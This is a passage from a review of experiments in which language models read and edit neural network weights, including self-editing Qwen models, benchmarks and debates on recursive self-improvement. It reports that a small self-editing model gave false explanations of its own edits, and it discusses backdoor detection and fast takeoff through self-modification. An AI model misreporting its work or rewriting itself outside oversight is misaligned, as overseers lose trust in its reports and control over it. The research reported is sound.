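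Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, suggest that luck matters a lot. In three separate searches for an edit to improve the same model's maths, each limited to 50 runs, Astra gained 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. The best edit changed 1,023 weights in a single column, while the worst changed more than a million.

The maths edit also raised the model's score on SciBench, a set of science problems, from 1.4% to 21.5%, a larger gain than Astra got from an edit made for SciBench. This is consistent with a single obstacle having limited many skills.

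Astra's edits improved Qwen3.5-9B much less, by at most 3 points, on SciBench. This larger model had fewer faults to repair and already scored 97.7% on MATH-500. Astra rejected one edit that raised accuracy on practice problems from 55% to 84% but slightly lowered it on MATH-500. It kept the original weights in 6 of the 16 searches that Hu and colleagues ran.

### Comparing the edit with ordinary methods

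Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent researcher could have made the Qwen edit and would have done it the same way. Researchers already use a technique called activation steering, in which they compare hidden states on two kinds of text and push the model along the difference. Wang and colleagues showed that Astra's edit is a special case of this, in which the strength of the push depends on the current hidden state. They credit Astra with one good choice, which was to use short invented texts that gave a more effective direction than the model's real answers did.

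Goedecke compares weight editing to a language model writing machine code, which is impressive but works less well than writing source code and compiling it. Goedecke expects AI to speed up AI research by improving training. Weight editing can still matter even if it isn't a superhuman skill. Honnibal also thinks a human engineer could have done the work, but notes that models from a year or two earlier would have failed at all these tasks.

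A simple program can also replace most of Astra's search. Astra found u in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours choosing columns and strengths. Barry wrote this choice as a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve. If h lists how active each unit is at a given token, and v lists how much of u the edit adds to each column, the push along u at that token is v·h. The program looks for the v with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + …, that satisfies

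v·h ≤ −δ for looping tokens, and |v·h| ≤ ε for productive tokens

This requires a push of at least δ away from looping where the model loops, and almost no push elsewhere. No v meets every condition, so the software penalises violations. It had to solve the problem only a couple of times, at about a minute each. The resulting edit changed only an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. When Barry also replaced Astra's texts with a simple detector of repetition, the score was 47.8%. Both versions still relied on Astra's choice of layers.

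The comparison with training matters more for self-improvement. Syed fine-tuned only the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients, using correct answers the model had given with thinking switched off. Generating the answers took about an hour, and training took about seven minutes on one chip. Fifty examples worked almost as well as 7,111. Under Takehi and colleagues' test conditions, Syed's edit scored 45.7%, compared with 52.1% for Astra's. But Syed's edit did better with any token limit up to 16,000, scoring 39.5% against 6.7% at 4,000 tokens.

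Reasoning about the weights gave roughly the same accuracy as a small fine-tuning run and took longer, but the resulting edit was easier to understand. Astra based its edit on an explanation of the fault, and a direction, a list of columns and the number 6 describe the edit almost completely. Syed had to analyse the fine-tuned weights afterwards to find out that much of their effect was a nearly constant shift in every hidden state.

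The two methods did produce different improvements. Combining Astra's edit with a larger gradient edit at half strength raised the score to 62.2% and halved the number of tokens per answer. An AI improving a model could therefore use both, but it would still be relying partly on ordinary training.

### Networks written from a program

Astra's Breakout network scored 517 points, while a network of the same design that Takehi and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps scored 25. The trained network was probably a weak baseline, since other researchers have reported about 680 points after careful training, though they may have scored the game differently. In Asterix, another video game, Astra's network scored 53 and the trained one 55, and in Seaquest the scores were 53 and 89. In Go, Astra's network won 54% to 55% of games against two small trained networks when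 Astra could not run its network while writing it, and 81% to 84% when Astra was allowed 50 runs.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the Breakout test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To rule out the possibility that Astra had memorised the weights, the researchers asked it to write networks for a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game. These networks averaged 515, while a network written for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

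Astra appears to design a program first and then translate it into weights. In its Breakout network, the first layer calculates where the ball will land and the second moves the paddle there. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. Claude Opus 5.5 and another copy of Astra each translated the network back into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The network ignores the bricks, and neither model found any connection to them.

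Training produces weights very different from those in Astra's network. A Breakout network trained by reinforcement learning uses nearly all of its weights, and their typical size is 0.08, while the nonzero weights in Astra's network have a typical size of 10 and go up to 1,000. A unit in Astra's network works like a switch with one purpose, which is rarely true of a unit in a trained network.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) tested language models on an unpublished game, with the rules provided. The networks the models wrote handled new levels better than networks of the same design trained on the levels the models had seen, because the rules contain information that a few levels don't. But the study concludes that writing a program is still better when a program can solve the task. The Turing researchers found the same. Astra's networks scored only half to two-thirds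 as high as its Python programs, and earlier models could write good programs for these games before they could write good networks.

People train networks mainly for tasks that no one can write a program for. The Turing researchers therefore asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without giving it any images to learn from. Astra wrote detectors for strokes and loops, and its networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Choosing the digit whose average image is closest to the image being classified gives 82%, and training a network of the same design gives 97%. Astra turned a general idea of what digits look like into working weights, but that idea left out much of the information in the training images.

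### How much a language model reads in raw weights

The game networks' weights were fairly easy to read. Each weight in the first layer belongs to a known square of the board and a labelled kind of object, such as "agent" or "obstacles". Goedecke needed three lines of code to turn these weights into a picture that shows Breakout's paddle along the bottom row and Pac-Man's maze. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got right answers for three of the games even from a model that runs on a laptop, in about an hour each. Over many more attempts at the Turing Institute, the same model was right 38% of the time, compared with 15% when the weights were shuffled, so it was getting some information from the weights, but not reliably.

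The Turing researchers then trained networks on new games, and Astra could tell much more about where things are on the board than about what happens there. In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but mistook the hitting action for one the player avoids. In another game, the player is an asteroid dodging shots from a spaceship. Astra described the layout almost exactly, but called the game Frogger every time and never worked out that the ship fires the shots.

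In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image networks and no tools, to separate arithmetic from guesswork. Claude's calculations were good. From the statistics stored in one network, it correctly inferred that the network had trained for about three steps. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of vehicles and animals, and found the pattern that separates vehicles from animals.

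Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which doesn't change what the network has learned. Claude still found the two groups at their new positions, but it named the classes by the dataset's usual order and misidentified every pair it interpreted. It also mistook networks trained on fast-food images for CIFAR-10 networks, and one trained on satellite photos for an animal classifier. Ahmed found no sign that Claude traced the computation through the middle of a network, and concludes that it combined local arithmetic with what it already knew about well-known datasets. Claude attempted most of these tests only once, and Astra may read weights differently.

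With Python, Astra could read some structure in the middle of a network. In three small text networks, it identified exactly the parts of the attention layers that copy earlier text, using a published interpretability method that Takehi and colleagues had not mentioned to it. But it couldn't tell from the weights which of two language models had been trained to flatter its users. Once it could see how the models' attention moved over texts it chose, it picked the right model in all three pairs, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

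Astra had similar results when looking for deliberate sabotage. The Turing researchers poisoned a 190-million-weight language model so that a particular keyword made it produce gibberish. Reading the weights as text, Astra picked out the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poisoning lasted throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came only at the end. It never found the keyword or described what the model would do, information an editor would need to repair the model.

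### Two benchmarks

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested these abilities more widely with WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks on small networks. The tasks range from compressing or repairing a network to proving that two networks agree. Astra could write its own programs and run a network up to 50 times, but it wasn't allowed to fit weights to the network's outputs. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances, or 83%. The researchers counted a miss as a failure only if they knew a permitted method that would have worked. Counting every miss would lower the pass rate to 76%.

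Success depended mostly on where the right answer came from:

| What determines the right answer | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 100% |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | 94% |
| The network's behaviour on data Astra hadn't seen | 514 of 742 | 69% |

Of the 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights. The other two were on a task in which Astra had to write a photo classifier from the names of the classes. Astra passed every instance in which a program had constructed the supplied weights, even when the program had shuffled and rescaled the units to hide the design. One such network contained six counters, and its outputs might repeat only after more than 10¹³ steps. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and used the Chinese remainder theorem to calculate the exact number of steps without running the network.

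An editor can settle a question like that mathematically because the weights fully determine the answer. A photo classifier's performance also depends on what photos look like, which its weights record only in part, though sometimes that is enough. Astra adapted classifiers to photos with missing colour values by using statistics that one layer had stored during training to work out how colours vary together. It passed 49 of 50 instances. Improving a language model is the hardest of the three cases, because training produced the weights and the model has to do well on text the editor hasn't seen.

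Many of the failures came from an assumption that Astra didn't check. In one task, it had to merge pairs of similar dog breeds into single classes, and it averaged each pair's output weights. Suppose a photo gives the last layer the inputs (3, 1), and the two breeds have the weights (3, 1) and (0, 2). Their scores are 10 and 2. The averaged weights, (1.5, 1.5), give only 6, so another class scoring 8 would win. Taking the larger of each pair of weights gives (3, 2) and a score of 11. Because the inputs are never negative, the merged class then never scores below either original breed. Astra failed all ten instances with averages or something close to them. Once the researchers told it that the inputs are never negative, it found the better rule itself and passed eight of ten.

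This weakness may not last. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani chose 30 of the instances on which Astra had done worst and gave them to newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29, compared with 13 for the original. Of the 15 that depended on unseen photos, it passed 14 and the original passed 1. Choosing instances on which the original did badly exaggerates the gap, but the newer model solved 16 of the 17 that the original failed.

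WEBench deliberately excludes large networks. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, included language models with up to 7 billion weights among 42 tasks. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if an edit damages other abilities. These are the averages for two of the models they tested:

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
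| Writing networks | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Telling impossible edits from difficult ones | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

GPT-6.1-sol skipped four of the repair tasks, and the benchmark counts runs it flags for possible rule-breaking as zero until a person reviews them, so the true scores may be higher. Even so, as on WEBench, the agents did well on small networks and on networks written from scratch, but poorly on changes to trained language models. No agent's repair worked nearly as well as one fitted with gradients. The agents also had trouble distinguishing a skill blocked by a fault from one the model had never learned, which is the difference between Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 270M. Marasini and colleagues tested neither version of Astra, so it is not yet clear whether the newer model's progress on photo classifiers extends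 to language models.

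## Language models that edit their own weights

GPT-6 Astra edited networks far smaller than itself. In November 2026, two studies each gave a language model its own weights to edit. Fan and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B, and *Self-WSP* used Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that Astra had edited. Both models became better at maths, but there was much more evidence that the 27B model knew what it was changing.

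### One session of the 27B model

A session starts with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. The model can check an edit with a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Fan and colleagues ruled out changes to the output layer and edits that only rescale a whole block. Such edits can act like a higher sampling temperature, which makes the model choose tokens more randomly.

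One session went like this:

1. Answers had a limit of 4,096 tokens, to keep the tests fast. In the starting sample, 80.5% of answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were right. The model wrote that its reasoning was sound but that it didn't "converge to conclusions efficiently".
2. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers. They differed most in the late layers, so it tried removing the difference there. The edits made things worse. In one test, one wrong answer became right and six right answers became wrong.
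3. After eight of its 20 runs, it guessed that the problem might start earlier in the network and moved to layer 8 of 64.
4. It averaged the hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers at that layer, took the direction between the averages, and removed 5% of it from the two matrices through which the layer writes its output.
5. It tested this edit on 20, 30 and 39 practice problems. Accuracy rose by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points, and the model submitted the edit.

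Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens. If the edit had no effect, a gain that large would occur about 4% of the time.

In an earlier session, the model examined an answer that repeated the same four sentences until it reached the token limit. It found that its hidden states returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens, and it removed half of the "loop" direction from ten matrices. This helped on ten looping problems that the model had picked itself but made almost no difference on a broader set of 30, and the model withdrew the edit.

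### Eight attempts from the same starting point

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Before the model submitted an edit, their software tested it on 256 reserved problems and showed the model the result. They ran eight sessions in this way and reported all of them:

| Session | Edit | Accuracy on the 490 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 57.2 |
| 1 | Faster forgetting in 7 layers | 57.8 |
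| 2 | Reversal of a measured direction in the last layer | 61.3 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrawn after the check | – |
| 8 | Slightly faster forgetting in 48 layers | 63.8 |

The "forgetting" edits change linear-attention layers, which store information from earlier text in a fixed-size memory that fades at a rate set by their weights. In session 8, the model sped up this fading by adding 0.5 to a setting in every such layer. The 6.6-point gain is well established, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 8.1. The check was much less precise. It gave the edits from sessions 1 and 8 the same 2.5-point gain, although one edit's gain turned out to be more than ten times the other's.

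Fan and colleagues' eight sessions were separate attempts at the same task, differing only in their random seeds. Every session started from the original weights, and the original model did all the editing. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one and did not build on it. Fan and colleagues describe the model as getting better and better over the sessions, but three results in random order would come out in rising order one time in six.

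The gains came from finishing more answers:

| | Answers finished (%) | Answers correct (%) | Correct among finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4 | 57.2 | 86 |
| Session 2 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 86 |
| Session 8 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 86 |

The last column hardly changes, so the edits don't seem to have made the model's finished reasoning more accurate. They also didn't make the model stop early and guess, which would have lowered that column. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop. Most of the other unfinished answers were simply long, and a higher token limit would presumably have let some of them finish without any edit.

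### Repairing a damaged copy

The best evidence that the 27B model understood something about its weights is its repair of a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy's layer 30 with random numbers, 200 times as spread out as the matrix's normal weights. The copy then solved none of 200 test problems. They had the intact model edit the copy, giving it access only to the damaged weights and telling it only that some values were corrupt.

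The model first attributed the damage to the earliest layers, but several edits there failed. It then divided the largest weight in each matrix it checked by that matrix's typical weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model capped every weight in the damaged matrix at 15 times the typical size, which reduced the largest from 10.1 to 0.108. It also wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread and capped weights in 19 other matrices.

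The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. It would have solved 55.0% with only the cap on the damaged matrix, and one problem with only the other 19 caps. So the model found the true cause, but its mistake about the other matrices lowered the score by 22 points. Although the model had tested the repair only on text, the repair also raised accuracy on six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the intact model.

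Guessing would probably have failed. The model's layers write their output through 128 matrices, and the session used 12 runs. Even if capping was already known to be the fix, an editor that capped one random matrix per run would have had about a 9% chance of capping the right one in the 12 runs. But this fault was unusually easy to see. Noise 60 times the normal spread left the model about as accurate as before, so the researchers had to use damage that any search for outliers would find. A weakness left by training may not stand out this much.

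Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. About 90% of the 2B model's code runs crashed in the self-editing task, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model added random noise to its weights. In each of its 17 tests, the edited version solved nothing, while the original solved 40% to 50% of the problems. The model still kept adding edits until almost the end of the session, then withdrew them. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. In the repair task, its code printed a number showing that the damaged matrix's values were far more spread out than those of the other matrices, but the model didn't comment on it.

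This suggests that understanding becomes more useful as models grow, but each smaller model completed only one session per task. The 27B model was also better at programming and at learning from failed tests. Fan and colleagues conclude that size improved "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself".

### A small model that continues as its edited self

In *Self-WSP*, a model with 0.8 billion parameters edits its own weights. It sees statistics and a sample of values from one or two blocks of its weights, and proposes a simple change, such as multiplying some of the values by a number. In the more successful version of the experiment, software tests each change on two batches of 128 practice questions. It keeps the change if the model answers at least three more questions correctly in total and does no worse on either batch. The changed model then answers the next questions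 and proposes the next edit.

In the best runs, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 7.0% to 32.2% on the harder MATH-500. Astra's best edit scored 66.9% on GSM8K and 49.5% on MATH-500. Some of the self-edits were tiny, and one model reached 24.2% on MATH-500 after changing only 16 numbers.

The editor's explanations were often false. In its most successful single proposal, it multiplied some first-layer weights by −1.979 and added the same number to the settings that control how fast the layer forgets. Its explanation was that somebody had multiplied these weights by −1.9795 by mistake and that it was undoing this. Undoing a multiplication takes a division, so the edit did the opposite. The number was an average that the model had just read. The edit still raised the number of right answers in the two practice batches, from 12 to 78 in one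 and from 20 to 87 in the other.

The editor also tended to change the blocks listed first. When the catalogue of blocks was in layer order, 62% of its edits were to the first layer, compared with 2.9% when the order was random. One of its explanations consisted entirely of the sentence "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from an answer to a practice question.

As with Astra's edit, the gain came mostly from breaking the model's loops. Almost all the answers that an edit made correct were ones the original model had never finished. Many different changes may break a loop. The setting that the model lowered by 1.979 is the logarithm of a forgetting rate, so this part of the edit alone would make the layer forget about seven times more slowly. The 27B model's best edit, by contrast, made its layers forget faster. The right change may differ between models and layers, but we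 would also expect opposite changes to succeed if almost any change sometimes helps.

### Why random edits are the right control

If an edit raises a score, the edit worked, but the editor may not have known why it would. Ahmed warned of this problem before either study appeared. Suppose 3% of random edits help. A run that tries 32 of them has a 62% chance of including at least one that helps, and 24 such runs are almost certain to produce at least one helpful edit. An editor that knows nothing can therefore produce impressive results if something else tests its proposals and keeps the good ones. To find out what the editor's knowledge adds, researchers need to replace the editor with one that chooses edits at random and keep everything else the same, including the number of attempts.

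*Self-WSP* compared self-editing with random search, using the version with a shuffled catalogue. On GSM8K, the best model from random search scored 32.8%, and the best self-edited model scored 31.9%. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same number of edits and reached 13.6% with about 70% more. The model's proposals were somewhat better than chance on one of the two tests. The researchers didn't run random search with the catalogue in layer order, the setup that produced the highest scores, so nobody knows how much of the rise to 62.2% random search could match.

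They also tried 352 single random edits on each test. On GSM8K, 24 of them scored above the range of ordinary variation and 78 below it. About 18 would score above the range by chance, so most of those 24 may not have helped. But the best one held up in further testing and scored 22.3%, nearly double the original score.

Fan and colleagues used other controls. They gave both versions of the model the same seeds, kept the final problems out of every session, and fixed the statistical test in advance, so the 6.6-point gain is very unlikely to be an accident of measurement. For the repair, they also tested each part of the edit separately. But they report no comparison with random edits, so it's unclear how much the 27B model's reasoning contributed to the gain. The best edit added one number to one setting throughout the network, and a random search over equally simple changes might have found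 it too. The edit from session 2 more plausibly depended on understanding, because it used a direction measured in the hidden states. When Barry tested Astra's similar edit of the 0.8B model, a random direction did far worse than the measured one.

The missing control matters more for larger models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to all the weights of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that a greater share of these changes improved the larger models. The failures of the 4B and 9B models don't contradict this, because the noise those models proposed had a typical size of 0.01, ten times as large as the noise in *Neural Thickets*.

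Gan and Isola also built a method on this, which makes up to 5,000 random variants of a model, keeps the best 50, and has them vote on each answer. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing the weights. Each of their variants adds its own fixed random numbers to the scores of the possible next tokens. With selection and voting, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 63.3% to 81.3% on MATH-500, while random changes to the weights gave 74.7%. Much of the gain in both methods comes from the vote, which the self-edited 27B model doesn't use. Even so, these results show how much testing random changes can improve a model without any understanding of its weights.

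A simple change can also serve as a control. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the 0.8B model, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%. Part of each edit had the same effect as raising the sampling temperature. That part alone raised the score to about 21%, roughly a third of the gain, and anyone can get the same improvement by changing the temperature setting. The rules in Fan and colleagues' sessions exclude the obvious ways of producing this effect by editing the weights.

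### Whether editing skill compounds

Self-editing is recursive only if the edited model is better at finding the next edit. Fan and colleagues didn't test this, but they propose future work in which an edited model runs the next session.

*Self-WSP* comes closer, because it includes runs in which the original model always proposes the edits and only the model answering the questions changes. On average, this frozen editor did about as well as one that kept changing. That is weak evidence against compounding, because these runs also used the shuffled catalogue, where most edits achieved little, so the two editors may have been nearly the same. There is also reason to expect no benefit from a changing editor, because the edits mainly helped the model finish when it reasoned at length before answering, and it proposed edits with that reasoning switched off.

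Longer runs didn't show compounding either. In one GSM8K run, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 62.2% over eight more rounds, but that run was among the best of 12. The GSM8K runs that the researchers had picked in advance, to see what happens without selection, gained little after the fourth round, and the best of them fell from 53.3% to 51.6%. In 12 eight-round runs on MATH problems, the edits that the software kept did not, on average, change accuracy on separate validation questions.

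Both models could also improve only so much in this way. If the 27B model finished every answer and were right as often as on those it finishes now, it would score about 86%. That estimate is probably too high, because the unfinished problems are likely to be harder. Raising the score further would require an edit that improves the reasoning itself, which none of the submitted edits visibly did.

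A direct test would have the original model and an edited model each edit fresh copies of the same network, then compare their average gains. It would need many sessions because the results vary widely. The 27B model's eight sessions produced an average gain of 1.4 points, counting withdrawals as zero, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the edited model's average gain were twice as large, showing this reliably would take at least 50 sessions with each model. At three hours per session, that is about 300 hours on a single chip, plus the time to evaluate the edits.

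## What complete interpretability would add

The language models that edited their own weights worked from a few clues, such as a direction in the hidden state or one unusually large number in a matrix. Complete interpretability would let an AI explain every part of its network and predict the effect of any change. Nobody is close to understanding a large model this well, but several writers think it would allow much faster self-improvement than training successors does.

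### The case for a faster route

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a forum post from 2023, describes the most radical version. An AI works out the algorithms its network has learned, writes them down as ordinary code and then improves the code. Any parts it can't explain can remain a neural network. The AI would need its weights and "pen and paper" but no training runs, so a shortage of training data or compute wouldn't hold it back. It would also avoid the problem Salib described, because it would edit code it can read instead of training a successor whose goals it can't check. The post concludes that no laboratory should let an AI examine its own weights.

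Lermen gives a smaller example in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*. An AI might realise that its working memory is too small for research and enlarge it directly. An AI that can't see how its own network works might notice the same weakness without knowing how to fix it. Lermen expects AI to speed up AI research in either case, but considers a very rapid takeoff much more likely if the AI understands what it is changing. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* similarly reserves the "hard" kind for an AI that rebuilds itself to need less compute or data while keeping exactly the same memories and goals.

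Some forum writers expect the gains to come from many small changes, because AI systems are better at simple, repetitive work than at conceptual breakthroughs, and tuning millions of small circuits one by one is repetitive. With complete explanations, an AI could also remove a fault without side effects, or copy a skill from another network by translating that skill into its own hidden-state directions. All these changes would take little compute because the AI could predict their effects, whereas an AI that changes a training recipe has to train a network to find out what the change does.

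*Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* claims that most interpretability research will lead to more capable AI, not to better oversight. But it also argues that explaining an advanced AI's weights won't be enough to predict its behaviour. That will also take a model of the AI's surroundings, because it will do much of its thinking through them, for example in notes and programs.

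Rewriting a network as code may also save less than it seems to. The 2023 post describes the efficiency of such code as the shakiest assumption, since chips are already very good at multiplying matrices. Suppose 10 million weights do nothing but add two numbers. Running them takes 20 million operations per token, while code needs one. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a chip does the 20 million in 50 billionths of a second. An ordinary processor that takes a billion steps per second runs the code in one billionth. The code is therefore only 50 times faster, despite using 20 million times fewer operations, and moving the numbers between the two processors could easily cancel that gain.

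### What an edit has to beat

Training already includes an efficient way to calculate the effect of a small change to each weight. The backward calculation takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a program can get the network's output and all of these effects with three times the computation of a forward pass alone. For a network with 27 billion weights, changing the weights one at a time and rerunning the network would take 27 billion forward passes.

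The gradient also gives the best small change. If g is the gradient and δ is the list of changes to the weights, then for small changes

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ

where gᵀδ means multiplying each change by its entry in the gradient and adding up the results. Among all changes of the same length (the square root of the sum of their squares), the one directly opposite to g lowers the error most.

In the six-weight network, raising only the last weight by 0.01 lowers the error by about 0.015. Spreading a change of the same length over all six weights, in the proportions the gradient gives, lowers it by about 0.050. Even a complete understanding of the network could not lead to a better small change of that length for this example. It might lead to a better way to measure the size of a change, as optimisers such as Adam in effect provide, but that would improve the training recipe.

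This argument fails for large changes. If the second middle unit's sum is negative for every training example, the unit always outputs zero, and all three of its weights have a gradient of zero. Gradient descent will never change those weights, but an editor who sees that the unit is unused can set them to values that make it useful. The gradient also doesn't indicate when a slow part of the network could be replaced with a faster one that computes the same thing, because the error stays the same.

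### Small edits near a minimum

Training makes the gradient smaller as it approaches a minimum of the training error, where the gradient is zero. The effect of a small edit then depends on the next term in the approximation:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½δᵀHδ

H is the table of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. Where the error is at a minimum, it doesn't curve downwards in any direction, so under this approximation no small edit can lower it.

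An edit can still help if the training error isn't quite what the developers care about. Suppose the training error is lowest when a certain weight is 0, and H is 4 there, so an edit of size δ adds 2δ² to it. The developers actually want to minimise a target error of 2(w − 0.3)², where w is the weight:

| Edit to the weight | Rise in training error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.18 |
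| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.1682 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0 |

The smallest edit lowers the target error 59 times as much as it raises the training error. The edits that stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B from looping may have worked similarly, since a tiny change to the weights greatly increased the number of finished answers. But anyone with examples of the target behaviour can also compute a gradient for it, and a few minutes of fine-tuning fixed much of the looping. Direct editing therefore has the clearest advantage when someone can describe the target but has no examples or score to train on.

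Many models also stop training well before they reach a minimum. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, the ratio that the Chinchilla law recommends, and on 100 billion. Its average score on six tests rose from 51.2% to 58.1%. In principle, an editor could have achieved some of that gain without the extra training. But it would have had to find the edits with less compute than training on 80 billion more tokens, which the gradient could still guide.

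The formula also applies only to weights very close to the trained ones. Swapping the two middle units of the six-weight network moves its weights far from their trained values but leaves its error unchanged. Much better networks may exist equally far away, and complete interpretability might help an AI design one.

### Knowledge that the weights lack

Explaining a network doesn't add facts to it. If none of its training text gives a village's population, a full account of the weights can only confirm that the network doesn't know it. This limit applies more to facts that must be observed than to reasoning, because an AI can work out new consequences of what it already knows. Whoever edits the weights can also add knowledge of their own.

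In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) tested this by having four leading language models edit the weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each editor had up to 50 runs and 16 examples of a task to make the small model perform the task without examples in its prompt. The six tasks were giving antonyms, giving capitals, giving past tenses, translating into French, doubling a number, and adding 7 to a number. In most cases, the editor measured how examples in a prompt shift the small model's hidden state, then built that shift into the weights, typically by setting up a few units to recognise the prompt's format and add the shift.

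The editors' finished runs averaged 88.5% to 93.0% accuracy, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for four kinds of gradient training on the same examples. None of the differences was statistically reliable. The editors also had the advantage of knowing the tasks and writing extra examples for themselves. When Skianis and Likas allowed only the 16 given examples, three of the editors scored 79.5% to 85.8%, and gradient training scored 85.5% to 88.2%. The editors' changes were also more sensitive to wording. When the prompt was reworded as a question and answer, accuracy fell to 13% for one editor's edits and 48% for a small gradient edit.

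In another test, the editor was given the test questions without their answers. For the number tasks it wrote general rules that worked perfectly on new numbers, although one edit ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text. For antonyms, capitals and translations it stored the answers one by one, and at most 17% of answers to new questions were right. When the editor was given only 16 practice questions, again without answers, its finished runs averaged 94% on the test, probably because the small model already contained most of the answers and only needed to recognise the task. An edit can bring out such knowledge or add a rule, but each missing fact has to be added separately.

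### Patching a compiled program

Goedecke compares weight editing both to writing machine code and to patching a compiled program. A compiler turns human-readable source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions. Programmers can patch the binary, but they usually change the source code and recompile it. In this analogy, the training recipe is the source code and the weights are the binary.

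An edit to one model's weights is lost if its successor starts from random weights, but better training data can help every later model. Similarly, recompiling a program from its source code erases any patch made directly to the compiled program, whereas a change to the source carries over to every later version.

The analogy is weaker in two ways. Compiling a program usually takes minutes, while training a large model can take months, so patching the weights can save much more time than patching a binary. And a programmer can usually trace a fault in a binary to a line of source code, but a network's mistaken belief may come from thousands of documents, with no single part of the training process to correct.

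Programmers also have decompilers, which turn a binary back into something like source code. Complete interpretability would amount to a very good decompiler for networks. An AI could then edit the readable version, as the 2023 forum post imagines. Goedecke's analogy is therefore a good argument against patching weights that nobody can read, but it is less informative about what an AI could do with weights it fully understood.

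### Induction heads

Interpretability could also speed up progress without direct editing, if explanations of existing networks led to better recipes. One such explanation concerns induction heads. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which reads from its own selection of earlier tokens. An induction head helps the model continue repeated text, for example by predicting "Lovelace" after "Ada" when "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier.

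Each token has a key, which a head uses to find it, and a value, which the head then reads. A standard transformer needs two layers for induction. The first marks "Lovelace" as the word that followed "Ada", and the second searches for that mark. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes an experiment that mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, and deeper models developed this ability sooner.

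Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, turned this into a design for large models. Each head learns four numbers:

new key of token i = α₁kᵢ + α₂kᵢ₋₁

new value of token i = β₁vᵢ + β₂vᵢ₋₁

If α₂ and β₁ are 1 and the others are 0, "Lovelace" has the key of "Ada" but keeps its own value. A head whose query matches the key of "Ada" then attends to "Lovelace" in a single layer.

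The new design raised the average score on eight tests from 36.45% to 38.57% in a model with 2.9 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. It matched the standard model's final score after 340 billion tokens, about a third fewer. With 19 billion parameters, the score rose less, from 38.06% to 38.83%, and the design reduced the number of tokens needed to match the standard model by less than a tenth.

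Xu and colleagues owe much of this design to the explanation, which they used to decide what to change. Looking back further than one token didn't help, which also fits the explanation. But the new design could also be trained with higher learning rates (larger training steps), and they think this partly explains its larger advantage in the smaller model. Only 17 of the 128 sets of keys and values in that model ended up mainly pairing the previous token's key with the current token's value. A few heads may be enough for induction, but the others may have benefited in a different way. Earlier designs had also mixed neighbouring tokens, so people could have found this change by trial and error.

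### Attention sinks

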